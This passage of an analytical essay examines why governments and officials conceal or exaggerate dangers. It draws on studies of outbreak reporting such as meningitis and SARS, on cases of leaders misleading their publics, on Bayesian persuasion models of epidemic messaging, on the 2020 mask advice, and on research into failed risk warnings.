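Rumours of an outbreak reach trading partners whether or not the government reports it. In their published paper, Malani and Laxminarayan treat news stories and other informal sources as an imperfect outside signal, and conclude that these are less likely than better tests to discourage disclosure. Rumours are often wrong, and when a WHO office checked 40 rumours of outbreaks in early 2004, it found that 31 were false. In their 2006 draft, Malani and Laxminarayan suggest that even false alarms are useful, because they make silence more damaging for a government and give a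 country without an outbreak a reason to invite inspectors.

### Meningitis in Africa

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) looked for incentives to hide outbreaks by studying the reports of bacterial meningitis that 54 African countries sent to the WHO. After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated from 1988. The vaccine cost $55, too much for many travellers, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated enforcement on people from countries where the disease was endemic. A government that reported cases therefore risked making the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens.

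After a large outbreak in sub-Saharan Africa in 1996, the WHO set up a scheme to supply subsidised vaccine. To qualify, a country had to show that weekly cases in the affected districts had passed a threshold, so countries could now gain by reporting cases.

For each year from 1980 to 2002, the researchers recorded whether each country had reported any cases. They left out 1988 and 1996, when the rules were changing, and measured how the share of countries reporting cases changed each year. Before the Hajj rule, the share was almost flat. Under the rule, it fell by an extra 5.0 percentage points a year, which adds up to about 19 of the 54 countries over the seven years from 1989 to 1995. Once the vaccine scheme began, the share rose by 6.2 points a year relative to the original trend.

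The researchers used measles reports as a control, because neither policy gave countries a reason to report measles more or less often. Measles reporting showed no comparable changes. Measured relative to measles reporting, the fall in meningitis reporting under the Hajj rule shrank to 3.4 points a year, and the statistical evidence for it became weak. The rise under the vaccine scheme grew slightly, to 6.6 points, and the evidence for it remained strong.

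The pattern also depended on how easily a country could hide the disease. Twenty-one of the countries lie in the "meningitis belt", where large outbreaks are common, and nobody would have believed them if they had suddenly reported no cases. The number of countries reporting fell dramatically outside the belt, but far fewer countries inside it stopped reporting. This supports part of the argument that governments have an incentive to be honest, since countries that could not have hidden the disease mostly kept reporting it.

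Other explanations are possible. The Hajj rule could have reduced meningitis itself by getting more people vaccinated, but reports fell much less in the countries with the most cases, where vaccination should also have reduced them. The increase in reports could have come from the WHO standardising how countries reported meningitis when it introduced the vaccine scheme. Laxminarayan and colleagues expected this to matter most inside the belt, but the increase was larger outside it. They caution that an observational study cannot prove causality and that unmeasured factors could have affected the results.

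A country that sent no report may not have hidden anything. Its health ministry may have stopped looking for meningitis because it had nothing to gain from finding it. That would still be a response to incentives, but closer to wilful ignorance than to concealment.

Governments often say that they lack the staff and laboratories to report outbreaks promptly, and most international policy has concentrated on giving them more. *Concealing Disease* (Worsnop, 2019) examined how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found evidence that unwillingness caused delays, in addition to any caused by inability. Worsnop considers better surveillance critical but concludes that it may not be enough unless governments also reduce the economic and political harm that reporting causes. Malani and Laxminarayan give a similar warning about better tests.

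### SARS in 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) was a new form of pneumonia that killed about one in ten people known to have caught it. The outbreak began in southern China in November 2002. That month, health authorities in Guangdong province told the national health ministry about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases, but the national government did not tell the World Health Organization.

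According to Ge's *Empowered by Information* (2025), a system that scans the world's news media alerted the WHO on 27 November to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China. The WHO asked the Chinese government for more information, but the government dismissed the request. At the time, the WHO could not warn other countries about an outbreak without the consent of the country concerned. China also had no international duty to report the disease because, as the Transparency Policy Project notes, the rules covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever, and states routinely neglected to report even those.

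Hong Kong media then reported an epidemic, and on 10 February 2003 the WHO asked again. The next day the Chinese health ministry reported 300 cases and 5 deaths, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*. The government stressed that the outbreak was under control.

Later that month an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and passed the disease to at least 16 other people, including a tourist from Toronto and a flight attendant from Singapore. It spread around the world from there. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. Chinese scientists had found evidence in February that a new coronavirus caused SARS, but the government did not let WHO teams into Guangdong until early April. WHO scientists could not establish the link themselves until the middle of that month. By the time the epidemic was under control in June, SARS had infected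 more than 8,000 people and killed more than 800. Estimates of its cost to the world economy range from $30 billion to $100 billion.

The outbreak game helps explain China's silence about SARS. China had a great deal of trade and tourism to lose by reporting the outbreak. According to the 2006 draft, aid is a weaker inducement for a country with its own medical resources, and China had hospitals and virologists. Exposure was also little threat while the WHO had to keep what it knew confidential. Each official in Beijing ran only a small personal risk of catching SARS.

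It is harder to say how much of the epidemic the silence caused. Malani and Laxminarayan think that earlier reporting could have saved many hundreds of lives, most of those lost. That is plausible if foreign experts could have helped contain the disease in Guangdong over the winter. But China had already announced the outbreak when the doctor travelled to Hong Kong, so admitting that the disease existed was evidently not enough to prevent the infections at the hotel. The more damaging deception was probably the claim that the outbreak was under control, along with the months of silence before it, because both gave hospitals elsewhere less reason to prepare.

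The world was also lucky that the disease was not a deadly pandemic influenza. Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* explains that plans to contain such a pandemic depend on recognising person-to-person spread within about three weeks of the first case. China reported this outbreak to the WHO about twelve weeks after it began.

### When silence stops working

SARS led governments to finish a long-delayed reform of the International Health Regulations, the agreement that governs outbreak reporting. They adopted the new version in 2005 and it took effect in 2007. It widened the reporting duty to cover any public health emergency of international concern. It also allowed the WHO to share information from unofficial sources if a country refused to cooperate and the danger was serious enough.

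Ge theorizes that this mattered most for politically isolated countries. A country with close ties to the major Western powers reports willingly because it can expect generous help and mild restrictions, since those powers would suffer if its economy did. An isolated country can expect closed borders and little help, so it keeps quiet as long as it believes the WHO will too. If the WHO is going to publish anyway, silence no longer protects the country's trade, and *G* in the inequality almost disappears. The country then does better to announce the outbreak itself than to have the WHO contradict it.

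To test this, Ge counted the notices about each of 151 countries in Disease Outbreak News, the WHO's public bulletin, from 1996 to 2019. Ge measured isolation by how differently a country voted from the United States at the United Nations General Assembly. After the reform, the number of notices rose for countries isolated from the United States, relative to countries closer to it. It also rose for countries isolated from Britain, France and Germany, but not for those isolated from China or Russia. The increase was clearest for diseases that pose a high risk to travellers, which are the most likely to lead to border closures. This fits the theory that countries were responding to the threat of restrictions.

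The main weakness is that the WHO writes the bulletin. After the reform it could publish notices that a government would previously have blocked, so an increase might reflect the WHO's new freedom more than any greater willingness by governments to report outbreaks. Ge checked for this by removing notices that showed no sign of government cooperation, and the result held. But Quah, Jin and Hammer (2026) warn in *Reporting trends and seasonality in the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News* that the WHO publishes these notices selectively and that they do not fully represent the world's outbreaks. The size of Ge's estimate also varies more than fourfold depending on which other factors the analysis controls for, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

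Even if the reform worked, it had a drawback. In Ge's model, isolated countries that report a danger face strong restrictions and receive only limited help. They report because they can no longer hide the danger, and they still end up worse off than if they had managed to keep it secret.

### Pressure inside a country

These studies mostly treat a country as a single decision-maker, which Legal Planet warned against. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026) instead studied the people who report outbreaks. For *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, they surveyed 56 field epidemiologists (who investigate outbreaks on the ground) from 19 countries and territories and interviewed 16 of them.

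Half of the 56 respondents said a shortage of staff had a high impact on reporting, making it the most common complaint. But 24 said the same about fear of punishment or blame, 23 about fear of media exposure, 22 about pressure not to report, and 20 about fear of economic damage. One respondent wrote that disease control staff tend to conceal outbreaks because they think an outbreak reflects their own mistake.

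Some interviewees described local officials taking this gamble. In one country, provincial authorities refused to tell the central government that a hospital had reported an outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, apparently because an unusual disease would have made trouble for the head of the provincial hospital. Another interviewee, an epidemiologist, investigated cholera in a town that did not want to declare an outbreak because it depended on tourists. Talwar and colleagues also say that local delays in reporting set back the global response to COVID-19 by several weeks.

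Only 11 of the respondents thought that punishing people who fail to report would do a lot to improve reporting, compared with 33 who thought encouragement from senior officials would. These answers cast doubt on raising *F* as a solution. A health worker who already expects blame for the outbreak may respond to a new penalty for concealment by hiding the outbreak more carefully.

The survey shows that these pressures exist, but not how common they are. Training programmes forwarded the invitation and people volunteered, so epidemiologists with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Most respondents worked in lower-middle-income countries. Only eight worked in high-income countries, and most of those eight thought economic fears had no effect on reporting.

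### Hiding a danger from one's own people

Apart from the survey, this evidence concerns what governments tell the WHO and other countries. It has some bearing on what they tell their own citizens, because a government can rarely warn its people without foreigners hearing. If a health ministry tells a port city to boil its water because of cholera, neighbouring countries will learn of the outbreak too. Fear of foreign sanctions can therefore give a government a reason to mislead its own people, even if it would otherwise be happy to inform them. Britain's wish to protect its beef exports during the BSE crisis is a possible example.

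However, a government that sends no report to the WHO has not necessarily deceived its own citizens. It could warn local doctors and vaccinate whole districts without sending any figures abroad. The meningitis study therefore shows that governments may respond to incentives when they report to outsiders, but not that African governments misled their citizens about meningitis. But some of Talwar and colleagues' respondents did describe governments withholding information from their own public while investigating an outbreak.

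A government also has more to lose by deceiving its own people than by deceiving other countries. In the outbreak game, the government ignores deaths abroad but counts deaths at home. Citizens who know about a disease can take precautions, which lowers the risk of an epidemic much as medical aid does. A government that cares about its people should therefore be more willing to warn them than to warn its neighbours, provided it can do so without the neighbours finding out.

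Individual officials may have reason to hide a danger, because a warning benefits the public but embarrasses the officials. In the contaminated blood affair, if the health department had been franker, it would have had to explain why it was still supplying the riskier treatment. Citizens who learn of a danger can stop buying beef, sue a ministry or vote against a minister, and officials may also fear public panic.

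The findings about suspicion and testing probably apply here too. If people already avoid beef because they distrust the government, a ministry has less to lose by admitting that beef might be dangerous. A new test that makes the danger undeniable also makes admitting it more damaging, so an official who could have mentioned a vague early result may prefer to hide a clear one.

The evidence is weakest for dangers that would kill the people who hide them. Meningitis epidemics kill roughly 3,000 to 10,000 people a year in sub-Saharan Africa, but officials who hide one are mostly risking other people's lives. The record of outbreaks therefore probably exaggerates how often officials would hide something they thought likely to kill them and their families. That record is a better guide to how they behave when they think the danger is remote or expect to deal with it before anyone notices. According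 to Talwar and colleagues, some local officials delayed reporting outbreaks because they believed they could control the disease themselves.

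## The case that governments mislead people to steer them

In a passage of Plato's *Republic* that Coffey quotes, Socrates allows rulers to lie for the benefit of the city and forbids everyone else to lie. Some modern officials deceive the public because they think people would choose badly if they knew the truth. They may exaggerate a threat to win support for a war, or play down a disease to keep people calm, even if they gain nothing personally.

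This motive reverses the effect of shared fate. In the earlier inequality, Δ was how much an official thinks concealment raises the chance of a catastrophe. If she thinks a frank warning would cause a panic that made the catastrophe more likely, Δ is negative. Suppose, with the earlier figures for an extinction-level danger, she believes silence lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Silence is then worth five years' salary to her, while the expected penalty for exposure is only one year's salary. She hides the danger even if hiding it brings her no private gain, and the more she values her own life, the stronger her reason to hide it. Whether her silence does any harm depends on whether she is right about how the public would react.

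### Why leaders mislead their own people

Mearsheimer struggled to find examples of governments lying to each other, though he had expected plenty when he began his book, and he concluded that leaders lie more often to their own people. He attributes this to trust. No higher authority protects states from each other, so they are wary of what rivals tell them about anything important. But most citizens assume their own government is honest with them, because its main job is to protect them. Leaders also control the intelligence agencies, so the public usually cannot check their claims about a foreign threat, at least for a while.

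According to the book extract on History News Network, leaders turn to fearmongering when they see a threat and think honest argument cannot make the public appreciate it. People may take too little interest in foreign affairs, fail to understand the danger or lose their nerve. In 1950 President Truman's advisers thought the public would not fully support a large increase in defence spending, so they planned what they called a "psychological scare campaign". Experts are harder to fool, but leaders can turn the public against them. Leslie Gelb, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, admitted that he had at first supported the Iraq War partly because foreign policy experts had incentives to support wars to keep their credibility. Leaders may also think the public is sensible but the political system is too slow, and that only a frightened public can force it to act.

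Mearsheimer expects fearmongering to be more common in democracies, where leaders depend more on public opinion. He also expects more of it before wars of choice, those fought without a clear and imminent danger to a country's vital interests, because leaders do not need to exaggerate an obvious threat. This complicates Reiter's argument that elections make leaders careful about war. Needing voters' consent gives a leader a reason to avoid a disastrous war, but also to mislead voters about a war he has decided to fight. The theory does not settle whether democracies are more honest about dangers overall.

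Mearsheimer's theory covers "strategic" lies, which leaders tell for the good of the country, but not selfish ones. The United States Studies Centre's review calls this distinction dubious. Officials in the Bush administration may have believed that exaggerating the Iraqi threat served the country, but they had also learned from the 2002 congressional elections that looking tough on security won votes. This is a good objection. Critics who accuse AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of AI often allege a similar mixture of motives. Mixed motives also make the theory harder to test, because an official who gains from a deception can easily persuade himself that it serves the public.

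### The *Greer* and Iraq

In September 1941 the United States was not yet at war with Germany. On the 4th, the American destroyer *Greer* was carrying mail to Iceland when a British plane signalled that a German submarine lay about ten miles ahead. Rauchway (2023) recounts in *The Greer* that the ship located the submarine by sound and followed it for more than three hours without attacking, while the plane dropped depth charges and left. About two hours later the submarine fired a torpedo, which missed, and the *Greer* replied with depth charges. According to the U.S. Navy's *As infamy dawned in the Pacific, war simmered in the Atlantic*, the *Greer* had been giving the plane information, which the ship's rules of engagement allowed.

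A week later, in his *Address over the radio concerning the attack upon the destroyer GREER* (1941, ibiblio), President Roosevelt said that the ship's "identity as an American ship was unmistakable" and that the submarine had deliberately fired on it. He did not mention the long pursuit. He announced that American ships would no longer wait for German submarines to strike first.

Mearsheimer considers this a noble lie. Germany seemed on its way to conquering Europe, and Roosevelt was trying to bring the United States into the war against it. Mearsheimer thinks he was right to deceive the public for that purpose. If he is right, Roosevelt deceived the public to prevent a catastrophe.

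The historian Rauchway thinks the standard charge against Roosevelt is unfair. Rauchway points out in a second essay, *Basics of the Greer speech* (2023), that Roosevelt's argument did not depend on the Germans having recognised the ship. Roosevelt said that firing without identifying it would be "even more outrageous", and the submarine's commander reported shooting at a destroyer with an unknown flag. This is a good answer to historians who treat the commander's ignorance as proof of a lie, but it does not excuse Roosevelt for leaving out that the *Greer* had tracked the submarine for three hours while a British plane tried to sink it. Listeners would have seen the encounter differently had they known this. The speech is therefore a clearer case of spin and concealment than of lying. The deception came out quickly, when the navy told a Senate committee about the pursuit in October and the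 committee's inquiry made it public, but Roosevelt kept his new policy.

Iraq is the stronger case. Mearsheimer accuses the Bush administration of three lies besides its false certainty about weapons of mass destruction. Officials said they had foolproof evidence that Saddam Hussein and Osama bin Laden were close allies, implied that Saddam was partly responsible for the attacks of September 2001, and said they were still open to a peaceful settlement when they had already decided to invade.

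Defenders of the war offered a different explanation for the mistake about weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people who searched for the weapons after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Saddam had bluffed about having them in order to deter Iran. George Tenet, the former head of the CIA, agreed. Mearsheimer replies that the group gave no evidence of a bluff and that Saddam had said several times, truthfully, that he had no such weapons. Even a successful bluff would explain only why officials believed in the weapons, not what they said about the 2001 attacks or their own willingness to negotiate.

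Mearsheimer thinks the public usually forgives a lie if the policy works. The columnist Richard Cohen, for example, wrote in 2005 that one could almost forgive Bush if the war had produced a better Middle East. Maxey's experiments suggest that voters punish deception even when the policy succeeds, but the participants knew about the deception, and a government that has just won a war may face fewer questions about how it began. A leader who expects to win may therefore not worry much about exposure, even if voters would punish him for it.

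These cases show that some leaders deceive the public for reasons of policy, but not how often. Mearsheimer acknowledges that he uses history to illustrate his claims and does not test them systematically. A proper test would also count the leaders who had the same incentives and told the truth. The United States Studies Centre's review adds further examples, such as the Clinton administration's portrayal of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic as a new Hitler, but more examples from one country do not show how common such deception is. Historians can read many of the United States government's old papers, so they may know more about its lies than about a dictatorship's. The finding that leaders lie mostly to their own people also depends on a narrow definition of lying. According to the review, Mearsheimer concedes that deception between governments would look fairly common if he included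 spin and concealment.

### Steering people who know what the government is doing

In Mearsheimer's account, leaders rely on the public's trust. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a persuader can sometimes steer even fully rational people who know what the persuader is trying to do. Its example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible, and the same arithmetic works for a government facing an epidemic.

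Suppose 30 of every 100 epidemics are severe and 70 are mild. People stay at home only if they think an epidemic is at least 50% likely to be severe. The government wants them at home every time. If it tells them nothing, they think the chance is 30% and never comply. If it always tells the truth, they comply in the 30 severe epidemics. But it can do better by announcing a rule in advance and sticking to it:

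1. When an epidemic is severe, it always sounds the alarm. This happens in 30 cases out of 100.
2. When an epidemic is mild, it sounds the alarm three times out of seven, which adds another 30 cases.
3. In the remaining 40 cases, it says that the epidemic is mild.

The alarm sounds in 60 cases, and half of them are severe. The chance that an epidemic is severe, given an alarm, is therefore

30 ÷ (30 + 30) = 50%

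which is just enough to make people stay at home. They comply 60% of the time, twice as often as under honesty, although they know the rule and draw the right conclusion from every alarm.

This works because people stay home if they think there is at least a 50% chance that the epidemic is severe. An alarm sounded only for severe epidemics would make them certain, so the government also sounds it for some mild ones, and people still stay home. If it sounded any more false alarms, people who heard one would put the chance below 50% and ignore it.

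People lose the benefit of the information. They make the right choice in 70 cases out of 100, by staying at home in the 30 severe epidemics and going out in 40 of the mild ones. They would also be right 70 times if the government told them nothing and they always went out.

A government that wants people at work can use the method in reverse. Suppose 60 epidemics in 100 are severe, so people would stay at home if they heard nothing. The government can reassure them in all 40 mild epidemics and in 40 of the severe ones, or two thirds of the severe total. People who are reassured then put the chance of a severe epidemic at 50%. If they go to work when undecided, they will go in 80 of the 100 epidemics.

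Officials can steer people without lying. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's version, the prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but has to report its outcome honestly. A health ministry could choose a test that always detects a severe epidemic but often classifies a mild one as severe, and then publish every result. Officials who already know that an epidemic is mild but sound the alarm anyway are engaging in threat inflation, even though the public knows they sometimes do this.

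### When a government would rather tell the truth

Governments also have to weigh people's health against their livelihoods, a trade-off that De Véricourt, Gurkan and Wang (2021) added to the persuasion model in *Informing the Public About a Pandemic*. They found that a government that puts the economy far ahead of health has an incentive to play the danger down, and one that puts health far ahead has an incentive to exaggerate it. A government that weighs the two about equally should always tell the truth.

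In the model, each person compares what they would lose by staying at home with the risk of going out, which depends on how severe they think the disease is and how many other people are out. The government knows the true severity and wants to minimise a weighted total of economic and health costs. The online appendix by de Véricourt and colleagues gives the exact range in which full disclosure is always best, which is a weight of 50% to 80% on the economy and the rest on health. Within this range, the temptations to downplay and to exaggerate the severity cancel out, so a government can care up to four times as much about the economy as about health and still have no reason to mislead anyone.

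Outside the range, the best policy depends on the disease and on what people already believe. An economy-first government plays down the danger when the disease does fairly little harm to health and the public is already worried, while a health-first government exaggerates the danger when the harm is great and the public is unconcerned. In the most extreme cases, the government says nothing.

The model is more reassuring about catastrophes, because even a government that cares only about the economy tells the truth if the disease is harmful enough. People are already so cautious about such a disease that news of a severe epidemic keeps few more of them at home, while believable news of a mild one sends many back to work. A government that cares only about health would say nothing, because the harm from news of a mild epidemic would outweigh the benefit from news of a severe one.

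In the model by de Véricourt and colleagues, greater inequality makes a government less likely to exaggerate the danger and more likely to play it down. Inequality here means how much the cost of staying at home varies between people, with the average held fixed. It probably has this effect because a small increase in fear can change many people's minds at once when everyone would lose about the same by staying at home, but changes fewer when some would lose almost nothing and others their whole income. A less harmful disease shifts the government's policy in the same direction.

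*When to downplay the severity of COVID-19*, a summary from ESMT Berlin, where two of the three researchers work, explains the result in terms of governments hiding or manipulating data to skew people's views. But people in the model know the rule the government follows and are right on average, so the model describes a much more open kind of steering than secretly manipulating the figures.

Even a government that wants only the best for its people may gain by being vague. Hu and Zhou (2020), in *Disclosure in Epidemics*, modelled a disease that could fill the hospitals. If people think it is very severe, those who are probably not infected rush to hospital and take places from those who probably are. Hu and Zhou prove that full transparency is never the best policy when this can happen. In their main case, the government reveals the mildest and most severe levels but gives the same vague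 message about every level in between. People who hear that message expect a disease just severe enough to fill the hospitals without overwhelming them.

The government reveals the worst levels of severity because hiding them would make people overreact to mild diseases. To keep people's average estimate down, it would have to give the same vague message about more of the mild diseases too. Hummel and colleagues earlier made a similar prediction, that a manager whose interests match those of investors discloses extremely bad news. However, the more infectious the disease, the more levels the government hides, until it hides all the high ones.

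Vagueness can also backfire. *Bayesian Persuasion for Containing SIS Epidemics with Asymptomatic Infection* (2023) models a disease that people can catch repeatedly without knowing whether they have it. Partial information can reduce infections, but if the government's message is too far from the truth, infected people may stop taking precautions, and more people may end up infected than under full disclosure.

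### When the government cannot bind itself

These results assume that a government can commit to a rule and that people believe the government will follow it. In the epidemic example, the rule requires the government to admit that the epidemic is mild 40 times out of 100. It would be tempted to sound the alarm those times too, because it wants people to stay home and an alarm would keep them there. But once people expect an alarm every time, the alarm carries no information. They go back to thinking that the chance of a severe epidemic is 30%, and compliance falls from 60% to zero.

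Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves more generally that a speaker who always wants the same response and can say anything cannot persuade a rational listener. Persuasion becomes possible if sending false messages has a downside for the speaker, if listeners can check the evidence, or if the speaker cares about his reputation or shares some of the listeners' aims. A government that wanted people at home only in severe epidemics would have no reason to sound a false alarm, so people could believe its warnings.

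*Strategic Communications with Socializing Agents under Unknown Public Health Threats*, a 2025 paper by Xu, Chen and colleagues, models a government that can also fine people who ignore its restrictions. The government does better if it can commit to a policy in advance, because it can then tie the size of the fine to the severity of the epidemic, and people can infer the severity from the fine. Without commitment, it would always choose the lowest fine that worked, and people could no longer learn anything from it. In a version of the model where the government values economic growth, it withholds information to make people less afraid, but mainly in mild epidemics. In the most severe ones, it imposes fines that stop everyone from going out.

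Little is right to doubt that models of commitment explain much real political persuasion, because governments seldom announce a rule for how often they will sound false alarms. A health ministry that handles an outbreak every few years might behave as if it had committed to such a rule, because it needs people to believe it next time. But that restraint is weak for a danger that comes only once.

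Real people are also less suspicious than those in the models. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, players were too trusting when others stayed silent, and Mearsheimer thinks citizens are similarly trusting of their leaders. So a government can sometimes steer people by deceiving them and hoping they don't notice, without committing itself to anything. The models are better evidence about which governments are tempted to mislead people than about what happens when they do.

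### Do people panic?

Officials who play down a danger often say they want to prevent panic. That aim was part of the reason for the British government's "sedation" policy during the BSE crisis. Sociologists use the term "elite panic" when people in authority have an exaggerated fear of how the public will behave. The WHO advises that panic is rare, especially when officials have been candid, which suggests that many of these fears are exaggerated.

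False reassurance can also cause the fear it is meant to prevent. Quartz's *Past pandemics show the danger of misinformation during Covid-19* quotes the historian John Barry, who writes that the authorities and the media destroyed people's trust during the 1918 influenza pandemic by falsely reassuring them, which turned fear into "panic and terror". People who had accurate information often behaved heroically. This is a historian's judgement, not a controlled comparison, and places where officials lied may have differed in other ways from places where they didn't.

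During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the risk communication specialists Jody Lanard and Peter Sandman similarly warned that governments can make people more mistrustful and more alarmed by overselling their chances of containing a disease (cited in Quartz's *Why governments shouldn't claim coronavirus is under control*). When the disease spreads anyway, people have to cope with both the danger and the discovery that officials misjudged it or misled them.

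However, people can do harm without panicking. Gans, in *Book excerpt*, compares an epidemic to a fire in a crowded theatre. Each person has a sensible reason to hurry to the exit, but if they all hurry they get in each other's way. Someone who buys a year's supply of masks during a shortage may be thinking clearly, but a nurse may go without one as a result. Officials could therefore be right to worry about hoarding even if panic is rare.

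### The advice on masks in 2020

By early March 2020, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, had told people to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public, and had added that health workers needed them. Gans, an economist, believed the official advice and told his colleagues early that month that it was stupid to wear a mask when travelling. In late March, Mike Ryan of the WHO said there was no specific evidence that masks would help if everyone wore them. About five weeks after Adams's statement, American officials began recommending masks.

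That June, Anthony Fauci, a leading US government adviser on the pandemic, was asked why officials had not recommended masks from the start. He said, in an answer that Hu and Zhou quote, that masks had been in very short supply and officials had wanted to make sure health workers had them. This was the theatre problem, because the shortage was real and officials feared that people would empty the shops if they heard that masks worked.

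Fauci's answer shows that the shortage influenced the advice, but not that every official privately believed masks would protect the public. Gans says the experts had learned nothing new by the time they changed their minds, but he also describes growing evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus and that masks stopped wearers from infecting others. Some of the early advice may therefore have been an honest mistake. The rest was at least spin, because officials used the fact that ordinary masks did not fully protect the wearer to claim, falsely, that masks were of no use to the public.

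The advice was probably costly. Gans cites economists' estimate that each additional mask wearer brought public health benefits worth $3,000 to $6,000. He argues that firms with idle capacity could have started making cloth masks earlier if officials had said people needed them. He also thinks the reversal made people less willing to believe the later advice, so governments had to rely more on compulsory rules, which cost more to enforce.

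The persuasion model helps explain the mistake. In the epidemic example, the government says an epidemic is mild only when it really is. Most people would rather not wear a mask, so, as Gans points out, officials should advise against masks only when they are clearly unnecessary. In 2020, officials told an already reluctant public that masks didn't work, and then had to persuade the same people to wear them.

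The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had suggested that officials be more honest and say that more masks would help everyone, that production was increasing, and that people with more than about two weeks' supply should give the rest to a hospital. Taiwan's government gave people an app that showed how many masks nearby shops had. No one can know whether frankness would have prevented hoarding in the United States, but the misleading advice did not reliably prevent it. Tufekci argued that people hoard more when they suspect the authorities of hiding something, as Soviet shoppers did when they joined any queue they saw before asking what it was for.

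### What reassurance and candour do

The effect of false reassurance is easier to measure when different people hear different messages. Gans describes a study of two Fox News programmes. In February 2020 Sean Hannity's programme dismissed the risk from COVID-19, while Tucker Carlson's, which aired an hour earlier, did not. By mid-March both were taking it seriously. Areas where Hannity had relatively more viewers than Carlson had 30% more cases on 14 March and 21% more deaths on 28 March, and the gap narrowed after that. The researchers used the change in tone to separate the effect of the message from other differences between the areas. Their results suggest that people act on reassurance from someone they trust, and that a few weeks of it can lead to deaths.

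This study is about television presenters, though, and people may react differently to a health ministry. It also compares a warning with a dismissal, while officials more often have to choose between a simple message and a complicated one. A better test would give some people a frank account, including the uncertainties and unwelcome facts, and others a soothing one, then measure how much they trusted the officials and followed the advice. Trust and compliance could move in opposite directions. For example, someone who learns that a mask gives only partial protection may trust the ministry more and still decide not to wear one.

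Exaggeration can also reduce compliance. The economist Emily Oster, whom Gans quotes, argued in 2020 that telling Americans simply to stay at home could discourage more modest precautions. People who believe that only staying at home is safe may see no point in wearing a mask on a necessary trip. During the AIDS epidemic, Gans notes, governments could not enforce safer sex, so they had to make people understand the risk and persuade them to change their behaviour.

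The case for misleading people to steer them is therefore strongest when a sudden rush would itself do the damage, as with masks or hospital beds, and when officials need to mislead people only briefly. It is weaker for a danger that develops over years, because people have less reason to rush, and officials have to keep up the deception for longer and lose the help an informed public could have given them.

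## The case that leaders are misinformed themselves

Officials have to know about a danger before they can hide or exaggerate it. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. According to the first official report to the Politburo, the Communist Party leaders who ran the Soviet Union, firefighters had put out the fire by 3:30 a.m., the staff were cooling the reactor core and nobody needed to leave the nearby town. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of Soviet and American documents, calls this report a complete misrepresentation.

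On this view, the deception that matters happens inside institutions. Subordinates hide bad news from their superiors, or one department hides it from another, and leaders repeat the false information in good faith, as leaders in Beijing did with inflated harvest figures before the famine of 1959–61.

### Why the leaders' own danger does not help

According to the incentive argument for honesty, people will disclose a danger if they would lose more in the catastrophe than they would gain by hiding it. But if a provincial manager hides the danger from the leader, disclosure depends on his incentives rather than hers. The leader may stand to lose everything and would have told the truth if she had known it, so the argument can be right about leaders even when the catastrophe happens. The threat of exposure does not help either, because a minister who believes that a reactor is safe isn't afraid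 of being caught in a lie.

A leader can be badly misinformed even if nobody tells a big lie. Suppose an engineer thinks a reactor has a 20% chance of failing, and his estimate passes through four managers on its way to the minister. Each manager reports two thirds of the figure he received, to avoid seeming alarmist. The estimate falls from 20% to about 13%, 9%, 6% and finally 4%. If the minister would close the reactor only at a risk above 5%, she keeps it running. She could multiply every figure she receives by five, but then she would overreact whenever her managers had been honest.

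This problem is probably less severe when the danger threatens everyone, including the managers. But a manager might still distort the figure a little, because he doesn't expect his own change to decide the outcome.

### Fifty cases of failed warnings

*Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission* (Chernov, 2015) examines why warnings fail to get through. Dmitry Chernov, who had trained Russian executives in crisis communication, wrote much of this doctoral thesis with his supervisor, Didier Sornette of ETH Zurich. They studied 45 past disasters, about 25 of them in detail, and five continuing risks, such as American shale gas and undisclosed software flaws. They found more than 30 recurring causes of failure. The table shows some of the main ones and the number of cases Chernov lists under each.

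| Cause | Cases listed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to look good to superiors | Most | Managers of Russian power stations sent headquarters soothing reports |
| Complacency after years without an accident | Most | The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had run for 40 years before the 2011 disaster |
| Close ties between officials and industry | 10 | Officials left government for jobs in industry |
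| Poor communication between organisations | 8 | Emergency crews at Bhopal, India, did not know which chemicals had leaked from a pesticide plant |
| Departments that communicate only through headquarters | 5 | The plant's Indian managers did not hear about accidents at the company's American plants |
| No reward for whistleblowers | 5 | Most whistleblowers ruined their careers |
| Fear of causing panic | 4 | Officials released news of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident in small doses |
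| Secrecy for national security | 4 | The Soviet army was unready for the German invasion of 1941 |

Chernov marks nine causes as present in most of the cases but does not give exact counts. Fear of panic appears in only four cases. In this sample, people seem to have hidden dangers to protect their own standing more often than to keep the public calm. The counts are only a rough guide, though, because they depend on how Chernov and Sornette read each case. They also list many cases under several causes, including Chernobyl under more than a dozen.

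The cases in Chernov's thesis only partly support the view that leaders are misinformed. In some, subordinates sent executives reassuring reports, and the executives lost time in which they could have prevented or limited the disaster. In others, workers or researchers warned managers, who ignored them, or executives knew about a defect and hid it from the people operating the equipment. Chernov does not give the number of cases of each kind, so the thesis cannot show how often leaders were themselves misinformed.

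Some of the cases involved no lying. In their book on the same research, Chernov and Sornette use "concealment" for both miscommunication and deliberate secrecy, though they write that deliberate concealment makes up a "surprisingly important part" of their evidence.

The biggest limitation is that they studied disasters. They chose the 45 past cases because failed communication had played a dominant role in them, so they were bound to find it in all 45. Even a random sample of disasters could mislead. Suppose 600 of 1,000 factories hide their faults, and 1% of factories have a disaster whether or not they hide faults. Six of the ten disasters would happen at secretive factories, and a researcher who looked only at disasters might blame the secrecy, without seeing the 594 secretive factories that had no disaster.

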